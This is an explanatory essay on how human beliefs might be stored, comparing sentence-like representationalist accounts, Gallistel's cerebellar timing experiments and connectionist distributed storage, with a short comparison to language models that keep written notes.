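# How human beliefs are stored, and whether neural networks differ

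## What it means to store a belief

To believe something is to regard it as true. People believe a great many things, such as that two and two make four, that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, and that there is still some milk. Hardly any of these beliefs cross a person's mind on a given day, yet they stay available, and people can act on some of them for years. Something in a person must therefore keep these beliefs, or at least keep the person ready to act on them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for about half a century over what that something is.

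Some people think a belief is an item in memory with a structure much like a sentence's. Others think a person's beliefs are spread across a single network of connections, no part of which belongs to any one belief. A third group doubts that the inner form matters much, because they think believing something is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. Some people claim that artificial neural networks differ from humans in how they store beliefs, because a network has no store of beliefs separate from the machinery that does its reasoning.

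*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a man named Henry who correctly believes that his car keys are in the refrigerator. What Henry believes is a *proposition*, which is what someone asserts in making a statement, as opposed to the words they use. Galileo would have said "La terra si muove", and an English speaker who says "the earth moves" expresses the same belief, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. Propositions are true or false, and people can take different attitudes to the same one. Henry believes that the keys are in the refrigerator, while his wife may only hope so, or doubt it.

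Henry believes that the keys are in the refrigerator even when he isn't thinking about them, such as during lunch or while he is asleep. Philosophers call this a *standing belief*, and they call the belief *occurrent* when the thought comes to him. When he later wants to drive somewhere, he goes to the kitchen, because he believes that the keys are in the refrigerator and that the refrigerator is in the kitchen. This step is an *inference*, used broadly here to mean any process that produces a new belief, answer or decision from information already held. An inference in this sense can be unconscious or bad.

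### Explicit representation and tacit belief

An *explicit representation* is an item in a system that stands for a proposition, so a reader can get the proposition from that item without inferring it from others. For example, a line in an address book explicitly represents where one person lives. The book may also imply that two friends live on the same street, but a reader has to compare two lines to find out.

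Henry's belief about his keys could well be an item of this kind, but many other beliefs could hardly be. In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) remarked that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, and guessed that this had never occurred to any of his readers, even though they had believed it for some time. They had not believed it from birth, but it seems very unlikely that they had considered the hypothesis as children, or had worked it out in their spare time from other things they knew about zebras.

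Such beliefs are easy to list. For example, people believe that New York is not on the moon and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thought this far too low, since he could surely list more than a thousand things he believed about salt alone. Beliefs about arithmetic make the list endless, so a brain that stored every belief separately would run out of room.

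A *tacit belief* is one, like the belief about zebras, that a person would accept at once but probably never stored as a separate item. On the usual account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, the proposition follows quickly from things the person does represent explicitly. This leaves the boundary vague, because quickness comes in degrees and there is no clear point at which a deduction becomes too slow to count as something the person believed all along. Writers also disagree about whether to call these beliefs before the question comes up, though some of that disagreement is only about the word. Dennett did, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says of a similar case, that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, that presumably nobody believed it before reading it, though one may want to say that they believed it tacitly.

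Psychologists use "explicit" differently, which matters for evidence about memory. *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* (Kirsh, 2009) describes explicit knowledge in their sense as what a person can put into words. Suppose someone memorises word pairs, such as "stove" with "desk", and two weeks later cannot recall most of them but relearns them faster than new ones. Psychologists call what remains implicit memory. Yet the trace in the brain might still be an explicit representation in the storage sense, one that the person can no longer bring to mind. Conversely, anyone can put the zebra fact into words, though probably nobody had already stored it.

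### How a neural network works

An artificial neural network consists of many simple elements called *units*. Each unit has a number, its *activation*, which it passes along connections to other units. Every connection has a strength, its *weight*, and multiplies whatever passes through it by that weight. The receiving unit adds up what arrives, adds a constant of its own (its bias), and puts the total through a fixed curve, often one that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, the activation of unit *j* is

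*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of each unit feeding into it, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight on that connection, *b*ⱼ the bias and *f* the curve. Say a unit receives activations of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −4, and has a bias of 0.5. The total is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, which the most common squeezing curve turns into about 0.62. To use a network, one sets the activations of its input units. These produce activations in the "hidden" units in the middle, and those in turn produce activations in the output units, which are the network's answer. Activations last only while the network is processing an input. The weights stay.

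Training sets a network's weights, which start as more or less random numbers. The trainer gives the network an input whose correct output is known and measures how far off the network's output is. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the error to calculate whether slightly raising each weight would increase or reduce the error. The trainer moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the cycle, usually a great many times.

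Ramsey and colleagues built a tiny network, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", as true or false. They coded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the property. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It then also gave the right answer for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

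If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a network of this size has 68 weights and five biases. No small group of these numbers holds the fact about dogs and fur. The network stores each fact across many weights and uses each weight for many facts. This is called *distributed storage*.

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is also a neural network, with a more elaborate layout and billions of weights or more. Much of its training consists of predicting the next fragment of a text. The weights normally stay fixed after training. When the model answers, it can draw only on these weights and on its *context*, the text it is processing, which includes the user's question and its own reply so far.

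### Three questions about storage

People tend to picture stored beliefs as cards in a filing cabinet. This picture implies that each belief is stored as a sentence, that one belief can be removed without changing the rest, and that storage is separate from thinking. These three claims are better examined one at a time.

*Format* concerns whether the stored item is structured like a sentence. Sentences have parts that recur in other sentences, and the arrangement of those parts matters. For example, "the policeman arrested the hippie" and "the hippie arrested the policeman" use the same words but assert different things. A sentence-like format need not be English. Dennett, who called the idea brain writing, allowed that position in space might distinguish one "word" from another and that differences in electrical potential might serve as word order. But he required a grammar, so that an investigator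 who knew the vocabulary and rules could read sentences not yet examined.

*Separability* is whether a person can gain or lose one belief without changing the others. People ordinarily assume that they can, and philosophers make this assumption part of a thesis called propositional modularity. Ramsey and colleagues imagine that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the keys are in the refrigerator. This story would make sense even if the belief were not stored in a single place. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence.

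Beliefs also depend on one another for their meaning. Henry could not have his belief without knowing something about cars and keys. Dennett took this further by imagining a future scientist who tries to wire into Tom's brain the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When Tom mentions the brother in a bar, a friend asks for the brother's name. Perhaps Tom is baffled by what he has just been saying, or perhaps he declares that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett concluded that the scientist has not wired in a belief in either case, and that doing so would require wiring in many others to fit around it. If he was right, a stored item might be separable from other items even though the belief, in the full sense, is not separable from other beliefs.

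*Separation from inference* means that the part of a system that holds information is distinct from the part that reasons with it. A novice faced with a dead appliance remembers that appliances do not start when unplugged and concludes that the plug needs checking, while an expert just checks the plug. Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986), a philosophy paper on what computer programs can be said to know, uses this case to distinguish a rule that a system has in memory from one that it merely executes. A rule in memory can serve as a premise, and evidence can count against it. A rule that the system only executes is just the way the system runs, and Cummins denied that executing it amounts to knowing or believing it.

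The division between stored sentences and the reasoner that uses them can never be total, though. A reasoner needs some information of its own, such as which stored sentences bear on which problem. Dennett, taking up a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's, pointed out that if the reasoner stored this information as sentences too, it would need a further reasoner to consult them, and so on without end. Some information therefore has to lie in the way the reasoner works. The dispute about belief is over where the ordinary facts are, such as those about keys and zebras.

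### Four systems compared

| System | Sentence-like items? | One belief at a time? | Store apart from the reasoner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with a theorem prover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic network of labelled nodes | Partly | Yes | Only partly |
| Network trained to answer true or false | No | No | No |
| Language model that keeps written notes | Notes yes, weights not visibly | Notes yes, weights not readily | Notes yes, weights in dispute |

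A database of logical formulas stores beliefs like files in a cabinet. It might contain "the keys are in the refrigerator" and "the refrigerator is in the kitchen", and a separate program, the theorem prover, would use rules of logic to deduce that the keys are in the kitchen. An operator can delete the formula about the keys without changing the one about the refrigerator or the prover. But the operator can't remove the conclusion about the kitchen while both premises remain, because the prover will deduce it again. Dennett considered a similar model of human memory, with a core library of sentences and an "extrapolator-deducer" that supplies other beliefs when they are needed.

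A semantic network is a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links. The psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed this style of memory model around 1970. In the version that Ramsey and colleagues drew, each proposition has its own node, so removing that node and its links removes one proposition. The labels serve some of the functions that grammar serves in a sentence, though nothing in the diagram is a string of words. When a question is asked, activation spreads from node to node, and the result depends on where it goes. The general rules that govern this spreading could be called the reasoner, but the search runs along the same links that hold the facts.

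In Network A, the same weights store the facts and compute the answers. To see what adding a fact would involve, Ramsey and colleagues trained another network, Network B, on the original sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no group of weights corresponded to the new fact. They conceded that such networks might have a hidden code that stores each proposition separately, but saw no reason to expect one.

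A language model can draw on both written notes and its weights. Suppose a model working as Henry's assistant writes in a file that he keeps his keys in the refrigerator, and the next day its software copies the file into its context. The note is a sentence, Henry can delete it, and the file is separate from the network that reads it. What the model can state about refrigerators in general comes from its weights, and it is harder to say what form that knowledge takes, whether it can be deleted, or whether it is separate from the network's processing. The two sources can also overlap. If a note records that Paris is the capital of France, deleting it won't change the model's answer, because the weights supply the same fact.

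None of these systems has a separate store whose contents are hard to change one at a time, but such stores are common. A road map, for example, is separate from the driver who reads it and contains almost no sentences, yet moving one town on it changes that town's distance and direction from every other town.

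## The view that beliefs are stored as sentence-like representations

Representationalists think that believing something means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation of it. On this view, Henry believes that his keys are in the refrigerator because his mind holds a representation with that meaning and uses it as a belief rather than, say, a hope. Many representationalists also accept the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *language of thought hypothesis*, which says that these representations have parts and a grammar, much as sentences do. A representationalist could reject this hypothesis and hold, for example, that people believe things by means of mental maps. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, accept the hypothesis but say that other representationalists need not.

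### Thoughts made of parts

The best-known argument for the hypothesis comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which attacked the then fast-spreading idea that the mind is a neural network. The argument starts with language. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because a learner can memorize any line of a phrase book without the others. By contrast, any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. The natural explanation is that the two sentences have the same words and the same grammatical pattern, so anyone who has mastered these can produce both.

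Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought, like language, has a property they called *systematicity*. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the two thoughts had no parts, there would be no clear reason why the ability to think one comes with the ability to think the other. They concluded that the thoughts must have the same parts in different arrangements, as the sentences do. They were willing to bet that the same was true of most animals' thoughts. Otherwise, one would expect to find animals that could learn to choose the picture in which the square was larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle was larger than the square.

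A related argument starts from *productivity*, the capacity to understand endlessly many new sentences and think endlessly many new thoughts. A finite brain could do this only by building thoughts from a limited stock of parts. But nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, and most readers can't understand "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The network theorists David Rumelhart and James McClelland used that sentence to argue that unlimited capacities are not central to human thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload a person's limited resources, since people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" and could follow much longer versions. Still, they preferred to base their case on systematicity, which doesn't assume an unlimited capacity.

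The parts of a representation also matter for reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One machine writes formulas on a tape and follows a single rule, which is to write P whenever a formula of the form "P and Q" appears there. The rule works for any two statements, however long, because the machine responds to the form of the formula. The other machine is a network in which activating a node labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". The labels only help people read the diagram, and changing them wouldn't affect how the network runs. The first node doesn't contain the second, and the link between them doesn't help the network infer C from "C and D".

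These arguments don't show that beliefs are stored as sentences. Maps also recombine parts, since the same church symbol can go anywhere on the sheet. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) defend the language of thought in *The best game in town*, but they grant that maps arguably build complex representations out of simple ones, so this feature alone doesn't establish a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed that a neural network could implement a sentence-processing system, as a computer's circuits do. Today's language models can easily tell who loves whom. Either a network can be systematic without processing sentences internally, or training has produced something close to a sentence processor inside these models, and the argument from systematicity doesn't show which.

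The arguments are also about thinking rather than storage. Suppose someone thinks that John loves the girl by combining representations of John, loving and the girl. It doesn't strictly follow that the belief keeps this form when the person isn't thinking about it. Storing it in the form the person will use is perhaps the simplest arrangement, but that is a separate argument for sentence-like storage.

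### The belief box

People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as Henry and his wife do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as another kind of systematicity and explain it by supposing that the attitudes are different relations to the same representation. In a picture that the philosopher Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Fodor developed, the mind has a belief box and a desire box, and the same sentence can go into either. Someone with "there is some milk" in the belief box may go to the refrigerator to get some, while someone with that sentence only in the desire box may go to the shop.

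Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that the belief box metaphor, on its best reading, makes no claim about storage. They take it to mean that the content of a thought is independent of which attitude someone takes to it. On this reading, the representations "in" one box could be scattered over the whole brain, and memory could be simple or complicated. They dislike the metaphor because it is natural to read the box as a place in the head where beliefs are kept.

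Proponents of this view also think that beliefs are literally stored, in the same sense that a computer stores representations. Psychologists already say that people store facts, such as that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, in what they call semantic memory. The memory that Trenton is the capital looks like just another belief, so anyone who thinks that people literally store it should say the same of beliefs in general.

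Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who thinks that beliefs are dispositions, asks whether a person who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than eleven, and fewer than 127. He presents this as a problem for representationalists, since the list never ends. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments could show which beliefs are stored and which are inferred only when needed. Other things being equal, making an inference takes longer than activating a stored representation, so a person who has stored only the number eight should agree more quickly that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127.

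The proposal makes the question testable, but the result would be hard to interpret. People have heard "eight planets" far more often than "fewer than 127 planets", and a network that doesn't store beliefs as separate items would probably also respond faster to the familiar statement. The difference in speed might show which beliefs a person has to work out, but not how the others are stored.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar distinction between losing a belief and losing access to it. Someone who gradually forgets an old acquaintance's name may fail to recall it but still recognise it on hearing it. The representation is presumably still there, but fewer processes can reach it. They use this distinction to respond to Schwitzgebel's cases of people who seem to half-believe something.

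### Nassau Street and the railroad

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, and a person who kept all his beliefs in a single store and used all of them when reasoning would have noticed. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him on different occasions, so he never put the three together.

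*Fragmentation* here means that a person's beliefs are divided into groups that come into use at different times and may contradict one another. Lewis was not a representationalist, and philosophers of several kinds accept the idea, because anyone who thinks a person can go on holding contradictory beliefs needs something like it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that representationalists can also explain it. They think the mind has several stores, and that two contradictory beliefs survive because they are in different stores and the person retrieves them at different times. Philosophers who take beliefs to be dispositions can say that Lewis was disposed to give different answers in different situations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this "just a restatement, and not an explanation, of the data", though they add that the disagreement is partly about method.

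If the only evidence for separate stores is that Lewis contradicted himself, then positing them also just restates the contradiction. Separate stores would begin to explain something if they predicted a further fact, for example that other beliefs about the railroad came to mind with one of the contradictory beliefs and not with the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer other evidence. They cite people who sincerely say that the races are equal but cross the street to avoid someone of another race, and propose that one store supplies speech and planning while another supplies quick, low-level behaviour. They also cite research on how automatically people come to believe things, which bears on how people treat false and retracted statements. The first piece of evidence is another contradiction, but it has a pattern, because the proposal links each kind of behaviour to a particular store.

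Lewis's Nassau Street example doesn't support the idea that beliefs are stored as sentences, because he would have been in the same position if he had kept two inconsistent sketch maps.

### Experiments on the format of thought

Since the 1980s, defenders of the language of thought have looked for support in experiments. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties that a language-like format would have:

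- It has separate parts, so that one can go without the others, as one can delete "square" from "a pink square object".
- Roles in it are independent of what fills them. "John" is the same item in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to subjects, as "John smokes" does.
- It has logical words such as "not", "or" and "if".
- The mind can draw inferences from it automatically, without help from English or any other spoken language.
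- It can stand for abstract categories, such as bottles in general, without specifying any shape or colour.

They predict that the six properties tend to occur together, but they don't claim that every language of thought must have all six. They look for this pattern where one might least expect a language, such as in vision, infants and snap judgments.

The psychologists Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham ran the experiment that comes closest to testing belief. Participants read statements about invented people, such as "if you see a green circle, you can conclude that Ibbonif is trustworthy", and a second statement that a purple pentagon would mean he was malicious. Then one of the shapes appeared. Afterwards the participants said what they thought of Ibbonif and took a test of implicit attitudes, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people connect a name with good or bad words.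 Their implicit attitudes depended on which shape had appeared. If such attitudes were mere associations, as many psychologists have thought, participants should have been neutral about Ibbonif, since everyone had read his name alongside both a good word and a bad one. Participants who read a conditional statement and then saw no shape formed no attitude either way.

In a further study, the shape that appeared was one the statement didn't mention, so nothing followed about Ibbonif. Kurdi and Dunham had separately checked which participants tended to commit the relevant fallacy. Those who did formed the implicit attitude that the fallacy would lead to, and those who didn't formed none. This is strong evidence that the participants' quick reactions came from an inference, sound or not, and that associations between words don't suffice to explain them. It is weaker evidence about storage, because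 once participants had combined the "if" with a shape, they only needed to remember that Ibbonif was bad, and a simple link between a name and a feeling could hold that. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that such a link should weaken or strengthen with repeated pairings, whereas these attitudes respond mainly to evidence. In another experiment they cite, a single statement changed people's attitudes more than 37 pairings did.

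In another group of experiments, the experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one of them is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, pick the other cup, which looks like reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". The psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that a child could succeed with two unconnected thoughts, "maybe it's in A" and "maybe it's in B", and drop the first when A turns out to be empty. They used four cups in two pairs, with a reward in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must hold a reward, while each of the other two cups only might. Children aged two and a half, who pass the two-cup test, failed this one. Three-year-olds passed, and five-year-olds did better. In a modified version, an African grey parrot called Griffin chose the right cup on nearly every trial, whereas guessing would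 have succeeded on a third of them.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take the parrot's success to show that an animal without language can combine "or" with "not". They suggest that the younger children fail because keeping track of four cups and two hidden stickers overloads their memory. Carey is not convinced. She and Brian Leahy have proposed that children and animals can exclude a possibility without any symbol for "or", by imagining one outcome and then, if that fails, another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer with an experiment in which chimpanzees could pull one rope or two to reach a pair of boxes. The chimpanzees usually pulled both ropes when the boxes were opaque and one when they could see inside, which suggests that they had both possibilities in mind at once. Even if this is right, it shows that they can represent "or", not that their thoughts are sentence-like, because a mind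 could attach logical operators to maps, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge.

Experiments on visual memory test the first property. People who have seen a picture of an open red book may forget that it was open but remember that it was red, or the reverse. They also sometimes swap features, remembering one object's colour as another's. A picture-like memory of the book would not naturally lose its colour and shape separately, because the same marks would show both. Similar effects occur when participants have to keep repeating words aloud, so the effects probably don't depend on silent descriptions in English. But Carey thinks the mind's representations of objects are picture-like all the same, and a loose set of features with no grammar would also lose them one at a time.

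The journal printed the article with thirty commentaries. In one that he co-wrote, the psychologist Joshua Hartshorne accepts that the mind has language-like representations but argues that nobody can understand them independently of the mind's other workings. Other commentators thought that a language of thought might be only a useful simplification of mechanisms that don't fully fit the description. The experiments can't easily rule this out, because they measure what people and animals do, and a mechanism that is only roughly sentence-like might produce nearly the same behavior.

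### A memory that the brain can read

If beliefs are stored as sentences, some part of the brain has to hold them and some process has to read them. The psychologist Charles Randy Gallistel has argued that brains must have a memory of this kind, most fully in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), written with Adam King. They argue that computing usually means combining values that arrive at different times. A desert ant that wanders in search of food and then runs straight home must keep a running total of its movements. If it is 12 metres east of its nest and walks 3 metres west, its nervous system can get the new total of 9 only by retrieving the 12. So it has to store each total and read it back when the next stretch of the walk ends. Without such a memory, the ant would need a separate internal state for every possible total, and the number of states would multiply with each further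 quantity it tracked.

Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly distinguished memory from program. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, works the same way however much tape it has, whereas adding units to a network changes the connections it computes with.

Something in the ant must hold the total, but it is less clear that this has to be separate from the machinery that adds. Neurons that keep one another active could perhaps hold the total while the ant is out and change it directly when the ant moves. Gallistel has therefore looked for a case in which a brain stores a definite value for longer, in a form that an experimenter could in principle find and read.

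He believes he has found one in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. If a tone always comes a fixed fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the tone. It times the blink so that the eye closes about when the puff is due, so it has learned a duration. The blink depends on *Purkinje cells*, large neurons that normally fire about 40 to 80 times a second and hold back the cells that would cause a blink. After training, the tone makes the Purkinje cells pause, and the eye closes.

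Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, analysed recordings from ferrets whose forebrains had been disconnected. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) In their most important experiment, they replaced the tone and the puff with direct electrical stimulation of the fibres that normally carry those signals to the Purkinje cell: the parallel fibres for the tone and the climbing fibre for the puff. The pulses to the parallel fibres were evenly spaced, so they contained no information about when the climbing fibre would be stimulated.

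The cells learned the interval anyway. The experimenters trained nine of the 22 cells with an interval of 0.15 seconds but kept stimulating the parallel fibres for 0.3 seconds. For five others, the interval was 0.2 seconds and the stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds. When the experimenters then left out the second signal, the cells paused and started firing again near the time it would have come, long before the stimulation ended. The pause was also the same whether the stimulation lasted 20 milliseconds or several hundred, and whether it came at 50 pulses a second or 500, so the first pulse seems to be enough to trigger the pause. A drug that blocks one kind of receptor on the Purkinje cell abolished the pause, while a drug that blocks the cell's known inhibitory inputs did not. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that the cell itself measures the interval, stores it in some molecular form, and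 reads it out.

This would be hard to reconcile with the usual theory of memory, in which learning changes the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The strength of a synapse determines how strongly one cell affects another, but it doesn't by itself stand for 0.2 seconds or anything else. Gallistel and colleagues complain that most theories of the engram, the physical trace of a memory, leave out this kind of information.

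In the rival account in *Flow of Time*, the timing comes from the network. A stimulus sets off a changing pattern of activity among the granule cells, the neurons that the parallel fibres come from. Different cells are active at different moments, so the pattern works as a clock for the Purkinje cell, and learning only has to strengthen or weaken the right synapses. Gallistel and colleagues think the experiment with the parallel fibres rules this out, because the electrode replaces whatever pattern the granule cells would have produced. They also considered whether the stimulation might travel backwards along the fibres and start a clock elsewhere, but found no known pathway by which this could cause the pause.

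Other researchers accept that the timing happens within the Purkinje cell but still place the memory in its synapses. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, propose a chemical process inside each synapse that could learn the interval. If they are right, the memory is synaptic but much richer than a single connection strength, and it would still include the stored duration that Gallistel argues for. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (2020) describes the exact mechanism as debated.

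There is also some evidence that memories can outlast synapses. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (2016) cites experiments on cultured neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which a long-term memory survived after drugs removed the synapses that had grown during learning. Like the work on Purkinje cells, these experiments concern simple reflexes.

A reflex is very different from a belief. The ferret's cell stores a number, with no subject or predicate, and the ferret learned it without using its forebrain. If Gallistel and colleagues are right, the same cell stores the interval, times it and acts on it. The memory has readable contents, but so far only that cell is known to use them, whereas a belief about car keys is available for planning, conversation and much else.

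### Format, separability and inference

Representationalists in Fodor's tradition hold that beliefs are sentence-like, even if other things in the mind are not. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that the mind also contains images, maps and associations.

Defenders of this view disagree about whether one belief can change without affecting others. If each belief is a separate item, a person could lose one and keep the rest, as Henry does when he wakes from his nap. But Fodor thought a person's beliefs form a single connected web, in which changing one could affect any of the others. Mandelbaum thinks they are divided into fragments, and that a change in one fragment may leave the others unchanged. Beliefs could have the same sentence-like structure on either account.

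Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that beliefs are separate from the processes that use them, in the sense that their kind of machine has a memory distinct from its program. The formulas in the memory have to be explicit, but the rules that operate on them may simply be built into the machine. The idea of a belief box doesn't by itself imply this separation. A representationalist could suppose that the sentences exist only while a person is thinking, and that the brain rebuilds them each time from a store in a quite different form. Most wouldn't welcome this idea, since they take a standing belief to be a stored representation, but neither systematicity nor the experiment with Ibbonif rules it out.

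## The view that beliefs are spread across one network

Connectionists think that people know things by having the right connections between their neurons, and that people use the same connections to think. If they are right, no part of the brain stores facts for another part to retrieve and reason with. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland developed this idea in the 1980s with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others.

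McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, asked what makes people smarter than machines, which were already quicker and more precise. People were far better at recognising objects in a natural scene, understanding language and remembering whatever the situation called for. They thought this was because the brain has many simple units working at once, and so can take many considerations into account together. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, gives the examples of making breakfast and playing soccer, where someone who gets one detail wrong does slightly worse but can still do the task. A program made of explicit rules copes less well, because each rule either applies or doesn't, and every exception needs another rule. Neurons are also slow. Corbi cites an estimate that a realistic model of the brain can't take more than about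 a hundred steps in sequence each second, which leaves little time for checking exceptions.

This case was weaker at the time than it sounded. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that connectionists ignored rival symbol-manipulating programs that learned to recognise patterns just as accurately and much faster. Neural networks have since become far better than their rivals at vision and language, which shows how much such a system can do, though a brain might still do it differently.

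Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) explain in *Distributed Representations* that the simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each thing its own unit, such as one unit for a person's grandmother. Connectionists mostly doubt that brains work like this. In their models, a pattern of activation across many units represents the grandmother, and the same units take part in many other patterns. Smolensky (1988) proposed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the activation values in these models correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. In his best-known example, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar are similar, but they share no identical part that one could single out as "coffee".

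Smolensky also remarked that the connection strengths, which people usually regard as the network's knowledge, serve as its program, like the program in a conventional computer. So a connectionist can't separate a memory from the program that reads it, as Fodor and Pylyshyn do. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model, described in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (1985), an event that sets off a pattern of activation also slightly changes the connections between the active units, and this change is the memory of the event. Each change adds to the earlier ones. Philosophers call this kind of storage *superposition*. Tim van Gelder, quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, defines two items as superposed if the same resources represent both.

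### Two facts in two weights

A very small network is enough to test whether one fact can be taken out of such a mixture. It has two input units and one output unit, and its output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. The network has to store the answers to two questions: whether dogs have fur (true, +1) and whether fish have fur (false, −1). Each question is entered as a pair of numbers, called a cue. The two cues overlap because both questions are about fur.

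To store a fact, one multiplies its cue by its answer and adds the result to the weights, which start at zero.

| Statement | Cue | Answer | Added to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (1, 0) | +1 | (1, 0) |
| Fish have fur | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Weights after both | | | (0.4, −0.8) |

For dogs, the network outputs 1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.8) = +0.4. For fish, it outputs 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.4. Both answers have the right sign, but they are weaker than +1 and −1 because the cues overlap, so storing each fact weakens the answer for the other.

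The network uses both weights to answer about fish, and the weight of 0.4 is the sum of +1 from the dogs and −0.6 from the fish. Nobody could tell from the weights 0.4 and −0.8 that the network held two facts, or which two. Yet subtracting the fish term, (−0.6, −0.8), leaves exactly (1, 0), and the network then answers +1 about dogs. So a fact can be spread over every weight in a network, share those weights with another fact, and still be separable from it.

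Deleting a fact this way requires knowing what to subtract, which the weights alone don't show, because countless pairs of facts would add up to the same two weights. The deletion also works perfectly only because of the way the network learned. If someone instead trains the network by repeatedly correcting its errors until it answers exactly +1 and −1, the weights end up at (1, −2). The corrections on the dog question add up to (2.5, 0), and those on the fish question add up to (−1.5, −2). Subtracting the fish corrections leaves (2.5, 0), which gives +2.5 for dogs, whereas a network trained only on dogs would give +1. The answers differ because part of the training on dogs went into undoing the effects of the training on fish.

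### The argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory is like Networks A and B, people have no beliefs. Stich had already suggested this in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky. *Eliminativism* about something is the claim that it doesn't exist, a view nearly everyone holds about witches.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, people ordinarily think of beliefs as discrete states that have meanings and help to cause other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour. The argument depends on this view, which is called *propositional modularity*. On this view, a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only where his keys are. A belief can also have no effect on what someone does at a given time. Henry might have long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching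 the bedroom.

Their main example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for that conclusion. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

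In a semantic network of labelled nodes, activation either reached the node about the hotel or didn't, so we can tell whether that belief was used. In Network A, the same weights encode many propositions, so Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "dogs have paws" helped produce its answer about fur. If Clouseau's memory worked this way, it would make no sense to ask which belief he used.

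They limited the argument to networks that use distributed storage and whose hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols. The network must also be meant as a theory of thinking, not of the wiring that runs some other system. A network that merely implemented a store of sentences, as Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, would leave the existing account of beliefs unchanged.

Beliefs could exist even if people are badly wrong about them. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus didn't show that the planets don't exist. Chemists and physicists did drop caloric, the fluid that supposedly made things hot, because nothing in the new theory of heat resembled it. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, but admitted that this was a judgment call.

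Their conclusion was also conditional. They took no position on whether human memory works like Network A, and they expected that critics of connectionism might argue in reverse that, because people plainly have beliefs, human memory can't work that way.

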